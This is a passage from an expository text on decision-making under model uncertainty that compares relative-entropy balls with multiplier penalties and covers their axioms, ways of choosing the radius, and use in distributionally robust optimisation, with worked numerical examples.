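Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, put both rules into one family. A person with variational preferences ranks an option by

V(u) = min over Q of { E_Q[u] + c(Q) },

where c(Q) is a cost that is never negative, is convex and is zero for at least one distribution. For the ball, c(Q) is zero if D(Q‖P) ≤ η and infinite otherwise. For multiplier preferences, c(Q) = λD(Q‖P). If c(Q) is infinite for everything except P, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

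Costs also let us compare how cautious two people are. One person is more averse to uncertainty than another if, whenever the first takes an uncertain option over a sure one, the second does too. For two people with the same utility function, this holds exactly when the more averse person's cost is at most the other's for every Q (provided utility has no upper or lower limit). The ball and the penalty cannot be ranked this way, because neither has the lower cost for every Q. Inside the ball, distributions other than P have zero cost under constraint preferences and positive cost under multiplier preferences. Outside it, their cost is infinite under constraint preferences and often finite under multiplier preferences. This is why the ball gives the lower value at a prize of 1 and the penalty gives the lower value at a prize of 10.

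The axioms of Maccheroni and colleagues concern options whose result in each state is a lottery with known odds. Most of the axioms, including uncertainty aversion, also appear in the earlier theorem of Gilboa and Schmeidler, but Maccheroni and colleagues use a weaker form of certainty independence. When two options are each mixed with the same sure prize in the same proportions, weak certainty independence requires that replacing that prize with another sure prize, while keeping the proportions, never reverses the ranking. In terms of utility, adding the same sure amount to both options never changes their ranking.

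These axioms barely restrict the cost. Hansen and Sargent compare this with expected utility theory, whose axioms imply that a person has some utility function but do not determine its shape. Deriving the ball or the penalty requires further conditions.

### Certainty independence and the ball

Full certainty independence also requires the choice to stay the same when the mixing proportions change, and the penalty preferences in the stakes example violate it. A person with λ = 2.47 takes a sure 4.2 over the coin bet with a prize of 10, which is worth 1.67 to them. If each option is mixed with a sure zero, in proportions of one to nine, the choice is between a sure 0.42 and a bet with a prize of 1. That bet is worth 0.45, so the person now takes the bet. A person with the ball values the two bets at 4 and 0.40, so they take the sure amount both times.

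Andrews and colleagues restate Gilboa and Schmeidler's result for statisticians who choose among estimators. Within variational preferences, certainty independence holds if and only if the cost is zero on some closed, convex set of distributions and infinite elsewhere. They also cite a 2002 result by Ghirardato and Marinacci that recovers the set from choices. A distribution Q belongs to the set exactly when the decision-maker is more averse to uncertainty than someone who maximises expected utility under Q.

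The set need not be a relative-entropy ball. For an event with probability 0.5 under P, the worst-case probability is 0.40 with either a ball of radius 0.0201 or a contamination set that gives the alternatives to P a weight of 0.2. For an event with probability 0.1 under P, it is 0.046 with the ball and 0.08 with the contamination set. Preferences based on either set satisfy certainty independence, so justifying the ball in particular would require a condition that links doubts about rare events to doubts about common ones in the same way the ball does.

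Neither Strzalecki nor Andrews and colleagues supply such a condition. Strzalecki axiomatises only the multiplier rule. The case for the ball therefore relies on certainty independence to justify using a set of priors, and on statistical arguments to justify the shape of that set.

### The sure-thing principle and the penalty

The penalty has a more complete foundation. Under Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, if two options have the same results outside some event, the ranking between them does not depend on what those shared results are. Andrews and colleagues give an example from applied statistics. A researcher first tests whether an experiment assigned half of its participants to treatment, as planned. If the test finds no problem, the researcher uses one of two estimators, and otherwise uses a fallback. The principle requires that the choice between the two estimators not depend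 on the fallback.

Constraint preferences can violate this. Suppose P gives three states A, B and C equal probability, and the radius is still 0.0201. One option pays 1 in A and 0 in B, and the other pays 0.42 in both.

- If both options pay 0.42 in C, their guarantees are 0.39 and 0.42, so the person prefers the steady option.
- If both options lose 10 in C, their guarantees are −4.02 and −4.06, so the person prefers the risky one.

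With a fixed neighbourhood, the opponent has a limited amount of relative entropy to use. When C is a disaster, nearly all of it goes to making C more likely, which leaves little for exploiting the gap between A and B. A penalty sets no such limit. The penalised value depends on a sum over states, Σ p_i exp(−u_i/λ). The term for C is the same for both options, so it cannot affect their ranking.

Strzalecki proved that this property singles out the multiplier rule. If at least three separate events matter to the person, preferences have the multiplier form exactly when they satisfy the variational axioms, a technical continuity condition and the sure-thing principle. The multiplier form includes expected utility as the limiting case of infinite λ. The distribution P is unique, and so is λ once the units of utility are fixed.

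The proof also shows why relative entropy appears, although it is in none of the axioms. Under the sure-thing principle, the person must rank options by E_P[φ(u)] for some increasing, concave function φ, a form called second-order expected utility. Weak certainty independence then requires that adding a constant k to every payoff leave all rankings unchanged, so φ(x + k) must be a positive multiple of φ(x) plus a constant. Only straight lines and functions of the form −exp(−x/λ), up to units, have this property for every k. A straight line gives expected utility, and the exponential gives the penalised value M(u). Replacing relative entropy with any other measure of nearness would therefore violate the sure-thing principle.

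Constraint preferences thus violate the sure-thing principle but satisfy certainty independence, and multiplier preferences do the reverse. Within the variational family, only expected utility satisfies both, so a person who accepts both principles cannot express doubt about P through variational preferences.

### Is the penalty only extra risk aversion?

The exponential form is open to an objection, because ranking options by −λ log E_P[exp(−u/λ)] is the same as ranking them by the expected value of −exp(−u/λ) under P. A seller who doubts P and penalises relative entropy at λ = 1.11 therefore charges the same price as a seller who trusts P completely and has the utility function −exp(−revenue/1.11). The two sellers would also agree about every other way of selling whose revenue depends only on values that P describes. QuantEcon lists the same formula separately as risk-sensitive preferences,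 and notes that a person with a single probability distribution apparently expresses no distrust of that distribution.

The objection is correct for choices of this kind. Strzalecki agrees that bets on states alone cannot distinguish multiplier preferences from expected utility, and traces the observation to Jacobson and Whittle. Someone who saw only the seller's prices, however many, could not tell whether the seller was acting from doubt or from risk aversion.

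This version of the objection does not apply to constraint preferences. Expected utility always obeys the sure-thing principle, so no utility function combined with P can produce the reversal in the three-state example. But the objection still applies in part, because the guarantee depends only on the distribution of payoffs under P. An observer could still describe the person as trusting P and having an unusual attitude to risk. Economists call such a person probabilistically sophisticated, meaning that one probability distribution accounts for every ranking, even though the person may not maximise expected utility.

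Multiplier preferences are also probabilistically sophisticated, so they cannot explain a preference for urn A over urn B in Ellsberg's experiment, just as the ball cannot when P covers both draws. Strzalecki's *Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences* shows that if the independence axiom of expected utility holds for bets on just one event, a person with variational preferences is probabilistically sophisticated only if they maximise expected utility. If such a person satisfies independence for bets on urn A and still dislikes urn B, they cannot be ranking all bets by a single probability distribution.

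We can separate doubt from risk aversion only if there are some odds the person does not doubt. In Strzalecki's axiomatisation, these are the odds of lotteries with known probabilities. A bet on urn A is such a lottery, so its value is its expected utility. The opponent can distort only the probabilities for the composition of urn B, which is a state of the world. With a prize of 1, λ = 2.47 and P at fifty-fifty for urn B, a bet on A is worth 0.50 and a bet on B is worth 0.45. For every finite λ the person strictly prefers urn A, as most people do. A second theorem in the same paper does without known odds and uses two sources of subjective uncertainty, only one of which the opponent can distort.

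Strzalecki also uses the urns to measure λ. The sure amount that a person finds as good as a bet on urn A reveals the curvature of the utility function, and the corresponding amount for urn B then reveals λ. Suppose the prize is $100 and the answers are $50 and $45. These answers are consistent with utility that is linear in money, which makes λ about $248. They also fit a ball around fifty-fifty with a radius of 0.005, in which the lowest chance of winning is 0.45, so an experimenter who asks about only one prize cannot tell which rule the person follows. Raising the prize to $1,000 would separate the two rules. If utility is still linear over that range, the bet on urn B is worth $450 with the ball and about $168 with the penalty.

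Part of the objection still holds. Multiplier preferences can always be described either as a response to an opponent who distorts P or as a stronger aversion to uncertainty from one source than from another. Choices between the urns can show that a person treats the two sources differently, and by how much, but not whether the person doubts a probability or merely dislikes bets of that kind. The distinction matters most to an adviser, who would want doubt about P to shrink as evidence for P accumulates but has no such reason to expect a taste to change.

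### A penalty around a set of models

So far P has been a single distribution. An analyst often has several, such as rival theories or a range of parameter values, and suspects that none of them is exactly right. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, call these structured models, because each has a scientific or economic motivation. All other distributions are unstructured, and serve only to express how the structured models might be wrong. With S for the set of structured models and relative entropy as the penalty, their criterion is

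min over P in S of { min over Q of E_Q[u] + λD(Q‖P) }.

They describe the unstructured models as a "protective belt" around the set. The criterion is no harder to compute than before, because for each P, the inner minimum is its penalised value.

In the urn example, let the structured models be all compositions of urn B with between 40 and 60 winning balls. A bet with a prize of 1 is worth 0.40 in the plain worst case over this set, and 0.45 under a penalty of λ = 2.47 around the fifty-fifty composition alone. With the same penalty around the whole set, the bet is worth 0.35, because the opponent first picks the composition with 40 winning balls and then distorts it further.

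The axioms in this work use two rankings. One is a considered judgement that can leave some options unranked. It puts one option above another only if the option does at least as well under every structured model, after allowing for errors in that model. The other ranking governs actual choices, and must be complete. Two conditions connect them:

- **Consistency.** If the considered judgement favours an option, the person chooses it.
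- **Caution.** If the considered judgement does not put an uncertain option at or above a sure one, the person takes the sure one.

Further conditions tie both rankings to the structured models. For instance, the considered judgement must rank two options equally if they are almost surely identical under every structured model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, when the set of structured models is compact and convex, conditions of this kind characterise a general version of the criterion, in which relative entropy is one of many possible penalties.

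They define a person as neutral towards misspecification if the person prefers one option to another whenever the first has at least as high an expected utility under every structured model. Within their framework, such a person must follow the plain maxmin rule over the set of structured models. A maxmin decision maker is therefore averse to not knowing which model is right, but does not fear that all of them are wrong.

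Their penalty has to be positive for every distribution that is not a structured model, whereas a ball around a single structured P allows many such distributions with no penalty. The ball therefore does not fit their framework unless the analyst counts every distribution in it as a structured model. By their definition, the person would then be neutral towards misspecification, although the usual reason for drawing the ball is the fear that P is misspecified. The conflict is partly one of definitions, but it also shows that the ball treats a distribution whose only rationale is its nearness to P exactly like P itself.

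People with a mild fear of misspecification still take some guidance from the structured models. With a finite λ, if all the structured models agree that one event is at least as likely as another, the person is willing to bet on the first event rather than the second when the prizes are the same. The fear affects only choices between options that differ in more than the chance of winning. For example, with a fair coin as the only structured model and λ = 2.47, the person takes a sure 0.47 over a bet that the model values at 0.50.

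Hansen and Sargent extend the idea by replacing the hard boundary of S with a second penalty. One weight applies to doubts about how likely each model is, and another to doubts about the models themselves. If the weights are equal and both penalties use relative entropy, the penalties combine into a single penalty on the joint distribution of models and data. This simplifies the calculations, but Hansen and Sargent find it too restrictive for many problems of interest.

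### Trusting part of a model

A hard set can also stop the opponent from distorting probabilities that the decision maker trusts. Andrews and colleagues propose constrained multiplier preferences, which apply the relative-entropy penalty but restrict the opponent to distributions that satisfy certain constraints. For the two urns, the constraint is that urn A gives even odds. The opponent can then distort only urn B, so at λ = 2.47 a bet on A is worth 0.50 and a bet on B 0.45. This reproduces Ellsberg's pattern with a penalty centred on the joint distribution of both draws, without treating urn A as a separate kind of lottery.

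Their axiom combines a constraint preference with a multiplier preference. The combined rule strictly prefers an option to a sure amount exactly when both can be split into two shares such that the constraint preference strictly favours the option's first share over the sure amount's first share, and the multiplier preference strictly favours the option's second share over the sure amount's second share. For a pair of tickets, one on each urn, the constraint preference values the ticket on A at 0.50 and the multiplier preference values the ticket on B at 0.45, so the combined rule prefers the pair to any sure amount below 0.95.

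When the constraints fix the averages of certain functions φ of the data at zero, the worst-case expected loss L, net of the penalty, becomes

min over β of λ log E_P[exp(L/λ − β·φ)].

This is the penalised value with the sign reversed for losses and one extra number in β for each constraint.

Andrews and colleagues apply the rule to estimation. Economists often write down a full model of the data but estimate it by matching only a few averages, called moments, hoping that these are less vulnerable to errors in the model. The alternative is maximum likelihood, which uses everything the model implies and is the most precise method in large samples if the model is right. Andrews and colleagues derive a lower bound on the penalised worst-case loss that any estimator can achieve as the sample grows, and construct estimators that reach it.

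With squared error as the loss, maximum likelihood is still optimal if the researcher imposes no constraints. The penalty replaces the squared error with an exponential of it, which gives large errors more weight, but in large samples maximum likelihood is optimal for any symmetric loss of this kind. Maximum likelihood is also still optimal if the researcher trusts the model only about the mean of the sample moments. Doubt about the model then lowers the guarantee but doesn't change the decision.

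The answer changes if the researcher also trusts the model about the variances and covariances of those sample moments. The optimal estimator is then the maximum likelihood estimate plus a correction proportional to how far the moments are from zero at that estimate. Trusting higher moments as well brings no further gain. In the running example, two teams run a medical or social experiment and the researcher trusts only one of them. The optimal estimator pools the data from both teams and then adjusts the result using the trusted team's moments. The common practice of discarding the rest of the model is optimal only for a researcher with extreme aversion to misspecification, meaning a λ close to zero.

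The correction depends on λ, and few researchers could say what value it should take. Andrews and colleagues therefore look for estimators that do reasonably well at every λ, in a simple case with one parameter and one trusted moment. When the moment-based estimator has twice the variance of maximum likelihood, the best possible penalised loss is close to that of maximum likelihood for large λ and close to that of the moment-based estimator for small λ. Two simple ways of combining the estimators keep the loss at most about 50% above the best possible at every λ they consider, and do nearly as well as a much more flexible combination. Andrews and colleagues leave researchers to decide whether to accept that increase in exchange for not having to choose λ.

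## How large should the neighbourhood be?

The radius of 0.0201 used so far is the relative entropy from a fair coin to one with a 0.4 chance of heads. A seller needs a better reason for choosing a radius, because the radius determines how low a price looks prudent. One approach is to consider which alternatives could be distinguished from P using the available data. Another is to treat the ball as a confidence region around an estimate, and a third is to infer the radius from a person's own choices.

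### Alternatives that data would confuse with P

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, propose guarding only against alternatives that a statistical test would often fail to distinguish from P. In their approach, people discard only the models that a finite record of data would refute, whereas rational expectations, the usual assumption in macroeconomics, has them discard every model that an infinite record would refute.

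Given n observations, a likelihood-ratio test picks whichever of P and Q makes them more probable. The detection error probability is the average of two error rates: how often the test picks Q when P is true, and how often it picks P when Q is true. It is one half when P and Q are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart or the record grows. Okubo (2018), in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, sets out the usual procedure, which works for λ or for η:

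1. Choose a trial value and find the worst-case Q for the decision at hand.
2. Simulate many records of length n from P and count how often Q has the higher likelihood.
3. Simulate as many from Q and count how often P has the higher likelihood.
4. Average the two rates, and try other values until the average reaches a chosen target.

The detection error probability for the coin can be calculated without simulation. With 100 tosses, the test picks the 0.4 coin over the fair one if there are 44 heads or fewer. A fair coin gives that result 13.6% of the time, and the 0.4 coin gives 45 heads or more 17.9% of the time, so the average error probability is about 16%.

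A formula gives nearly the same answer. If each observation is normal and Q shifts its mean by g standard deviations, the relative entropy per observation is g²/2 and the test errs with probability Φ(−g√n/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In terms of the radius,

detection error = Φ(−√(nη/2)).

For the coin, the exact error is 15.8%. This error is hard to compute in complicated models, so Anderson and colleagues also use Chernoff's upper bound, which in its simplest form is half of (Σ √(p_i q_i))ⁿ. The bound is loose, at 30% for the coin, but it falls with the exact error as the models become more different.

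The application is to financial markets. Investors who doubt their model demand extra return per unit of risk. For several sizes of that extra return, the table shows how easily the alternative they fear could be detected with 200 quarters of data. In the simplest model, the worst case shifts the mean of the shocks by a constant. The other model describes households that save to protect themselves against fluctuating income.

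| Extra return per unit of risk | Relative entropy per quarter, simplest model | Detection error, simplest model | Detection error, saving model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 24.0% | 23.1% |
| 0.20 | 0.020 | 7.9% | 5.4% |
| 0.30 | 0.045 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Actual returns imply a figure of about 0.25, and ordinary risk aversion explains little of it. Anderson and colleagues regard alternatives as hard to detect when the extra return is somewhat below 0.2. They conclude that doubt can explain a substantial part of the figure, but not all of it.

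Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) matched asset returns with detection errors between 1% and 5%, using US consumption from 1948 to 2006. Okubo replaced their simulations, at least 200,000 for each value of λ, with an exact formula and obtained detection errors of 3.0% for one model of consumption and 2.8% for another. At Okubo's values, matching the returns requires the strong assumption that investors fear an alternative that 59 years of data would distinguish from P about 97 times in 100.

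The target error rate is therefore a matter of judgement. With 100 observations, the formula gives a radius of 0.014 for a target of 20% and 0.054 for a target of 5%. For the seller with values uniform between 0 and 1, the guarantee at a price of 0.5 is about 0.208 with the smaller radius and 0.168 with the larger. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that their test is simplified, because it compares only two models, gives them equal prior odds, treats both mistakes as equally bad and requires a choice after a fixed amount of data.

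### A confidence region around the estimate

If P consists of observed frequencies, the ball can serve as a confidence region. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, recommend this for n independent observations on k possible outcomes. For 95% confidence, the radius is

η = (95% point of a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom) / (2n).

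When Q is close to P, 2nD(Q‖P) is approximately Σ n(q_i − p_i)²/p_i, which has the form of the chi-square goodness-of-fit statistic. The statistic has k − 1 degrees of freedom because the k probabilities must add to one. For another smooth divergence, the radius is multiplied by the second derivative at 1 of the function that defines the divergence. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the same rule.

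For 100 tosses of a coin, the radius is 3.84/200, or about 0.0192, and the ball contains every chance of heads from 0.402 to 0.598. The rule is exact only in the limit of large samples, but it is already accurate for 100 tosses. If the coin is fair, a ball around the observed frequency contains the true chance of heads whenever there are between 41 and 59 heads, which happens 94.3% of the time.

This ball is almost the same as the one from the detection test, and the agreement does not depend on the number of tosses. With two outcomes, the confidence rule always sets nη to 1.92, which the formula above converts to a detection error of 16.4%. By the same conversion, Okubo's 3.0% corresponds to a confidence level of about 99.98% for a single unknown parameter.

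A confidence region allows only for sampling error. A seller with 100,000 sales from a market that has since changed would draw a tiny ball around the wrong distribution. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) warns that a wrong reference distribution can make the confidence level meaningless. Fitting a model with few parameters carries a similar danger. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that the number of parameters can replace k − 1 in the rule, which shrinks the ball, but this assumes that the model is right. *Robust Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that if the model is wrong, a much larger set is needed to contain the true distribution.

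The 2019 work interprets a radius another way, by looking for a limit on the probability of a bad outcome under P that gives the same optimal value as the ball. The decision maker can then judge whether that much protection is sensible without having to believe that the true distribution lies inside the ball.

### Measuring the radius from choices

The radius can also describe a person's attitude. The question about Ellsberg's urns that Strzalecki uses to measure λ also measures η. Suppose P puts urn B at fifty-fifty, utility is linear in money, and a person values a bet on urn B at a fraction c of the prize. The radius is then

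η = log 2 + c log c + (1 − c) log(1 − c).

| Value of a $100 bet | Radius | Tosses that give the same radius by the confidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| $45 | 0.0050 | 383 |
| $40 | 0.0201 | 95 |
| $30 | 0.0823 | 23 |

The last column makes such answers easier to interpret. Someone who values the bet at $30 is about as cautious as a person who has seen 23 draws from the urn and wants 95% confidence.

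This measurement is imprecise when the aversion is mild. An answer of $46 instead of $45 lowers the radius by 36%, and an answer of $44 raises it by 44%. The method is also better suited to describing behaviour than to giving advice, because a radius inferred from a bet on an urn doesn't reflect how many sales a seller has recorded. Economists commonly assess risk aversion by asking about hypothetical gambles. Anderson and colleagues contrast this with robustness, for which they propose a hypothetical problem of choosing between models.

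### Many outcomes and continuous data

The confidence rule makes the ball too large when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose the seller has 100 past values, half of them above 0.5, and sorts them into bands of equal width. Narrower bands enlarge the ball because they add degrees of freedom, even though they give the seller no more information about whether a buyer would accept a price of 0.5.

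| Bands | Radius | Lowest chance of a sale at 0.5 | Guarantee | Detection error for that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.40 | 0.201 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.30 | 0.149 | 2% |
| 20 | 0.151 | 0.23 | 0.116 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.332 | 0.12 | 0.059 | below 0.01% |

With 50 bands, the seller guards against a sale probability of 0.12 after seeing half of 100 buyers with values above the price. (With only two observations per band on average, the chi-square approximation is also poor.)

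*Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) reports the same excess in simulations of a retailer who orders stock before knowing demand. Lam computed the lowest and highest expected loss over a 95% confidence ball built from 30 observations. The true expected loss should have fallen between them about 95% of the time, but it did so 99.6% of the time with five possible levels of demand and every time with ten or more.

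Lam's remedy is to use one degree of freedom whatever the number of outcomes, because the retailer needs to estimate only one number, the expected loss of a given order. Coverage then returned to between 94% and 96%. For the seller, this keeps the radius at 0.0192 and the guarantee at 0.201 however many bands there are. A cautious decision maker also needs only a one-sided bound. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the 90% point of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom then gives 95% confidence, which reduces the radius to 0.0135.

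Continuous data look like a worse problem. A ball around the raw record never extends beyond the recorded values, so its coverage of a continuous true distribution is zero. Lam shows that the bound on expected loss can still be valid. In the retailer's problem with continuous demand, the interval from the small ball contained the true expected loss 91.9% of the time with 20 observations and 94.5% with 50. The guarantee can therefore be reliable even though the set it comes from excludes the truth. (Lam's ball limits D(P‖Q) instead of D(Q‖P), but for small balls the two are nearly equal.)

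A radius based on one degree of freedom is large enough only for an option fixed in advance. A seller who compares many prices is likely to pick one whose guarantee happens to be too high. Lam therefore enlarges the ball until the bounds hold for all options at once. The size of the increase depends on how the payoffs of different options vary together.

Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves that the usual divergence sets are larger than necessary when the possible outcomes form a known, finite list. He compares them with the smallest convex set that, in large samples, gives each acceptable plan, considered separately, a high posterior probability of meeting its constraint. The divergence sets exceed this benchmark in every direction, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of unknown parameters.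 Gupta constructs practical sets that exceed it by at most a small constant factor. The result covers constraints that are concave in the unknown parameters, including expected payoffs, which are linear in the probabilities. He also shows that the size advantage over divergence sets disappears if the set must also protect against a particular convex quadratic function.

### One observation or many

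Relative entropy adds up over independent observations, so a radius has little meaning unless the modeller specifies which distribution it applies to. Suppose a bet pays the average result of 100 coin tosses. If a ball of radius 0.0201 surrounds the joint distribution, the opponent has to spread the distortion across the tosses and can lower the chance of heads on each only from 0.5 to 0.49. If each toss has its own ball of that radius, the opponent can lower each chance to 0.40, at a joint relative entropy of 2.01. Similarly, when another bidder joins an auction, the auctioneer has to decide whether the radius limits doubt about each bidder or about all of them together.

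A radius that stays fixed while data accumulate can also cancel the benefit of the data. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) studies a test of whether a random network has two communities or none. The probability of a wrong answer falls exponentially as the network grows, but a fixed radius can eliminate that decline in the worst case. A simple calculation shows the same effect. With a radius of 0.0201, the opponent can raise an error probability of one in a million under P to about 0.29%, and a probability of one in a trillion to about 0.10%.

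The response is to fix the product nη instead of the radius η. The detection formula depends only on this product, and the confidence rule also fixes it for a given number of outcomes. A seller who moves from 100 observations to 400 would then divide the radius by four. This is reasonable for doubts that more data can settle, but a seller who fears that next year's buyers will differ from last year's may have reason not to shrink the radius.

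### Carrying the parameter to a new setting

Economists often estimate risk aversion in one setting and use it in another. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, argue that doing the same with ambiguity aversion can give unappealing results, and that existing axioms offer little guidance on how to adjust it. Their example concerns an unknown growth rate over a short interval. The opponent distorts the prior, the decision maker's probabilities for different growth rates, and incurs a penalty of λ per unit of relative entropy. As the interval shrinks, a wrong growth rate does less damage, but the relative entropy between two priors stays the same. With λ unchanged, the opponent therefore distorts the prior less and less, and the allowance for ambiguity vanishes.

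Suppose annual growth is 0% or 4% with equal odds, payoffs are linear in growth, and λ is 0.02. Applied over a whole year, the penalty lowers the value of growth by 0.87 percentage points. If the decision maker applies the same λ month by month, the reductions total only 0.08 points a year. Hansen and Miao propose making λ proportional to the length of the interval, which restores the 0.87-point reduction. They call this adjustment ad hoc when they introduce it, but justify it because it gives a meaningful limit in continuous time.

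A ball around those odds has no such problem, because a radius of 0.0201 lowers worst-case growth by 0.4 points a year at any interval. But a fixed radius does not work if the doubt concerns independent normal shocks to growth with an annual standard deviation of 2%. The same radius then lowers worst-case growth by 0.4 points a year when applied annually and by 1.39 points a year when applied monthly. Here the radius has to shrink with the interval, since relative entropy adds up over months. Hansen and Sargent similarly argue that the form of a person's lack of confidence should depend on whether it concerns a prior, a likelihood or a prediction.

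Changing the model can matter as much as changing the interval. In one of Okubo's two models of consumption, shocks have permanent effects, and in the other they slowly fade. A detection error near 3% corresponds to a λ of 4.1 in the first model and 0.80 in the second. Using 4.1 in the second model raises its detection error to 35%, so a λ that represents strong doubt in the first model represents very little in the second. Anderson and colleagues conclude that λ should change with the setting if it represents doubt, and should presumably stay fixed if it represents risk aversion. If λ represents doubt, the analyst keeps the same detection error rate and recomputes λ or η for the new model and the length of its record.

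## How is it used in robust optimisation?

Early work on robust optimisation asked for plans that work for every value of an uncertain parameter, such as a cost or a demand, within some range. Hu and Hong observe that such plans can be excessively cautious, because they ignore any evidence about which values are likely. Distributionally robust optimisation treats the parameter as random and doubts only its distribution. For a decision x, a random quantity z and a loss ℓ(x, z), the planner solves

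min over x of { max over Q in the ambiguity set of E_Q[ℓ(x, z)] }.

If the ambiguity set is a KL ball, this is the same rule the cautious seller follows, with losses in place of payoffs. But the decision may have thousands of components, such as how much of each product to stock in a warehouse, so it matters whether a computer can find the best decision.

### One convex problem

With λ as one more decision variable, as described earlier, the duality formula turns the planner's problem into a single minimisation:

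min over x and λ ≥ 0 of { λ log E_P[exp(ℓ(x, z)/λ)] + λη }.

Hu and Hong prove that this expression is jointly convex in x and λ whenever the loss is convex in x. Any local minimum of a convex problem is global, so standard software can solve it reliably. The ball adds only one variable to the problem, however many outcomes are possible.

Ben-Tal and colleagues reached an equivalent problem for a finite list of outcomes with probabilities p_i. Theirs has one more variable, ν, which comes from the requirement that probabilities add up to one:

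min over x, ν and λ ≥ 0 of { ν + λη + λ Σ p_i [exp((ℓ_i(x) − ν)/λ) − 1] }.

Setting the derivative with respect to ν to zero gives ν = λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]. The last term then vanishes, which leaves Hu and Hong's problem. The longer form also allows other divergences and further linear restrictions on the probabilities, such as a known average demand. Ben-Tal and colleagues also show that interior-point methods, a standard family of algorithms, solve the relative-entropy version in polynomial time. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) rewrites the problem as an exponential-cone program, a form that some general-purpose solvers accept directly.

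This helps the seller from the earlier sections less. If P consists of fifty past values, revenue drops suddenly whenever the price rises past one of them, so the loss is not convex in the price. The seller has to compute the guarantee at each recorded value and choose the value with the highest guarantee. That is easy for one price but would not be for the prices of a hundred related products.

### Reweighting the data

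When P gives equal weight to n past observations, the problem becomes

min over x and λ ≥ 0 of { λ log[(1/n) Σ exp(ℓ_j(x)/λ)] + λη },

where ℓ_j(x) is the loss that x would have produced on observation j. A simple method for solving it follows from the derivatives:

1. For the current x and λ, compute the loss on each observation.
2. Give observation j a weight w_j proportional to exp(ℓ_j(x)/λ), scaled so that the weights add up to one.
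3. Adjust x to lower the weighted average loss Σ w_j ℓ_j(x), as if the weights were the true probabilities.
4. Raise λ if the relative entropy of the weights from equal weights exceeds η, and lower λ if it falls short.
5. Repeat with small steps until neither x nor λ changes.

A bakery, for example, makes loaves for $5 each, sells them for $10 and throws away unsold loaves. Over 20 days, demand was 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 loaves on four days each. Based on one degree of freedom, the radius η is 1.92/20, or 0.096. If the same pattern had appeared over 100 days, η would be 0.0192.

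| Loaves baked | Expected profit under P | Guarantee with 20 days | Guarantee with 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $80 | $60.9 | $71.8 |
| 30 | $90 | $53.3 | $73.9 |

A bakery that trusts its record bakes 30 loaves. With 20 days of data, a cautious bakery bakes 20. The worst case raises the weight of each of the four slowest days from 5% to 9.8% and lowers the weight of every other day to 3.8%. With 100 days of data, the cautious bakery also bakes 30.

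### Limits on the probability of failure

Planners often care more about the chance of a failure than about an average. A chance constraint requires the probability of a failure, such as a flood defence overflowing, to be at most β. The robust version requires this under every distribution Q in the ball.

Failure either happens or does not, so the calculation is the same as for a biased coin. If failure has probability κ under P, its worst-case probability is the largest q for which a coin with chance q is within relative entropy η of a coin with chance κ. The robust constraint therefore holds exactly when κ is at most some stricter limit β′, which solves

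β log(β/β′) + (1 − β) log((1 − β)/(1 − β′)) = η.

Hu and Hong give the same limit as an explicit maximisation,

β′ = max over t > 0 of { [exp(−η)(t + 1)^β − 1] / t }.

For a 5% limit and a radius of 0.01, they find that β′ is 2.5%. It falls to about 1.8% at a radius of 0.0201 and to 0.27% at 0.1. At a radius of 1, the planner would need a design whose failure probability under P is below four in a hundred billion. Few reference distributions are accurate that far into the tail, so with a large radius the plan depends on the part of P that data support least.

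The planner can solve the problem with the stricter limit using the same software as for the original problem. This may still be difficult, since chance constraints are often hard to solve even without ambiguity. A planner who wants to minimise the probability of failure, rather than cap it, can ignore the ball. The worst-case probability never falls when the probability under P rises, so the design that is safest under P is also safest in the worst case. Hu and Hong note, however, that if even the safest design fails with probability at least exp(−η) under P, the worst-case probability is 1 for every design, so the criterion does not distinguish between them.

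### Variance and likelihood

Under the small-radius rule, the worst-case expected loss is roughly the mean loss plus √(2η) standard deviations. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) proves that, under mild conditions, this approximation holds uniformly over all decisions when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Minimising the worst case is then nearly the same as minimising the average loss plus a penalty on the loss's variability, which statisticians call variance regularisation. The penalty discourages decisions that look good on average only because of a few lucky observations. Adding the penalty directly can make a convex problem non-convex, whereas the robust problem stays convex.

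Their method also gives a confidence interval for the lowest expected loss any decision can achieve. The upper end is the lowest worst-case expected loss over the ball, and the lower end is the lowest best-case expected loss over the same ball. If only one decision is optimal under the true distribution, the radius based on one degree of freedom gives the stated confidence level in large samples, even though the planner has compared many decisions. Lam's larger radius, described earlier, gives the stronger guarantee that the bounds hold for every decision at once.

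Duchi and colleagues also show that the robust decisions approach the true optimum as data accumulate, under nearly the same conditions that ordinary averages need to converge. The loss needs only slightly more than a finite mean. Heavy tails do less harm here than in the earlier examples because the ball is centred on the data and its radius shrinks faster than the largest recorded loss grows.

These results cover a family of smooth divergences, including relative entropy with its arguments reversed, D(P‖Q). For that divergence the method is empirical likelihood, which Art Owen developed earlier. When P is the empirical distribution of n observations, nD(P‖Q) is the log likelihood ratio between the observed frequencies and Q, so the reversed ball contains the distributions under which the data would not be too improbable. An interval built this way needs no separate estimate of the variance,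 and its lower end is never negative if the loss is never negative.

### The case for reversing the ball

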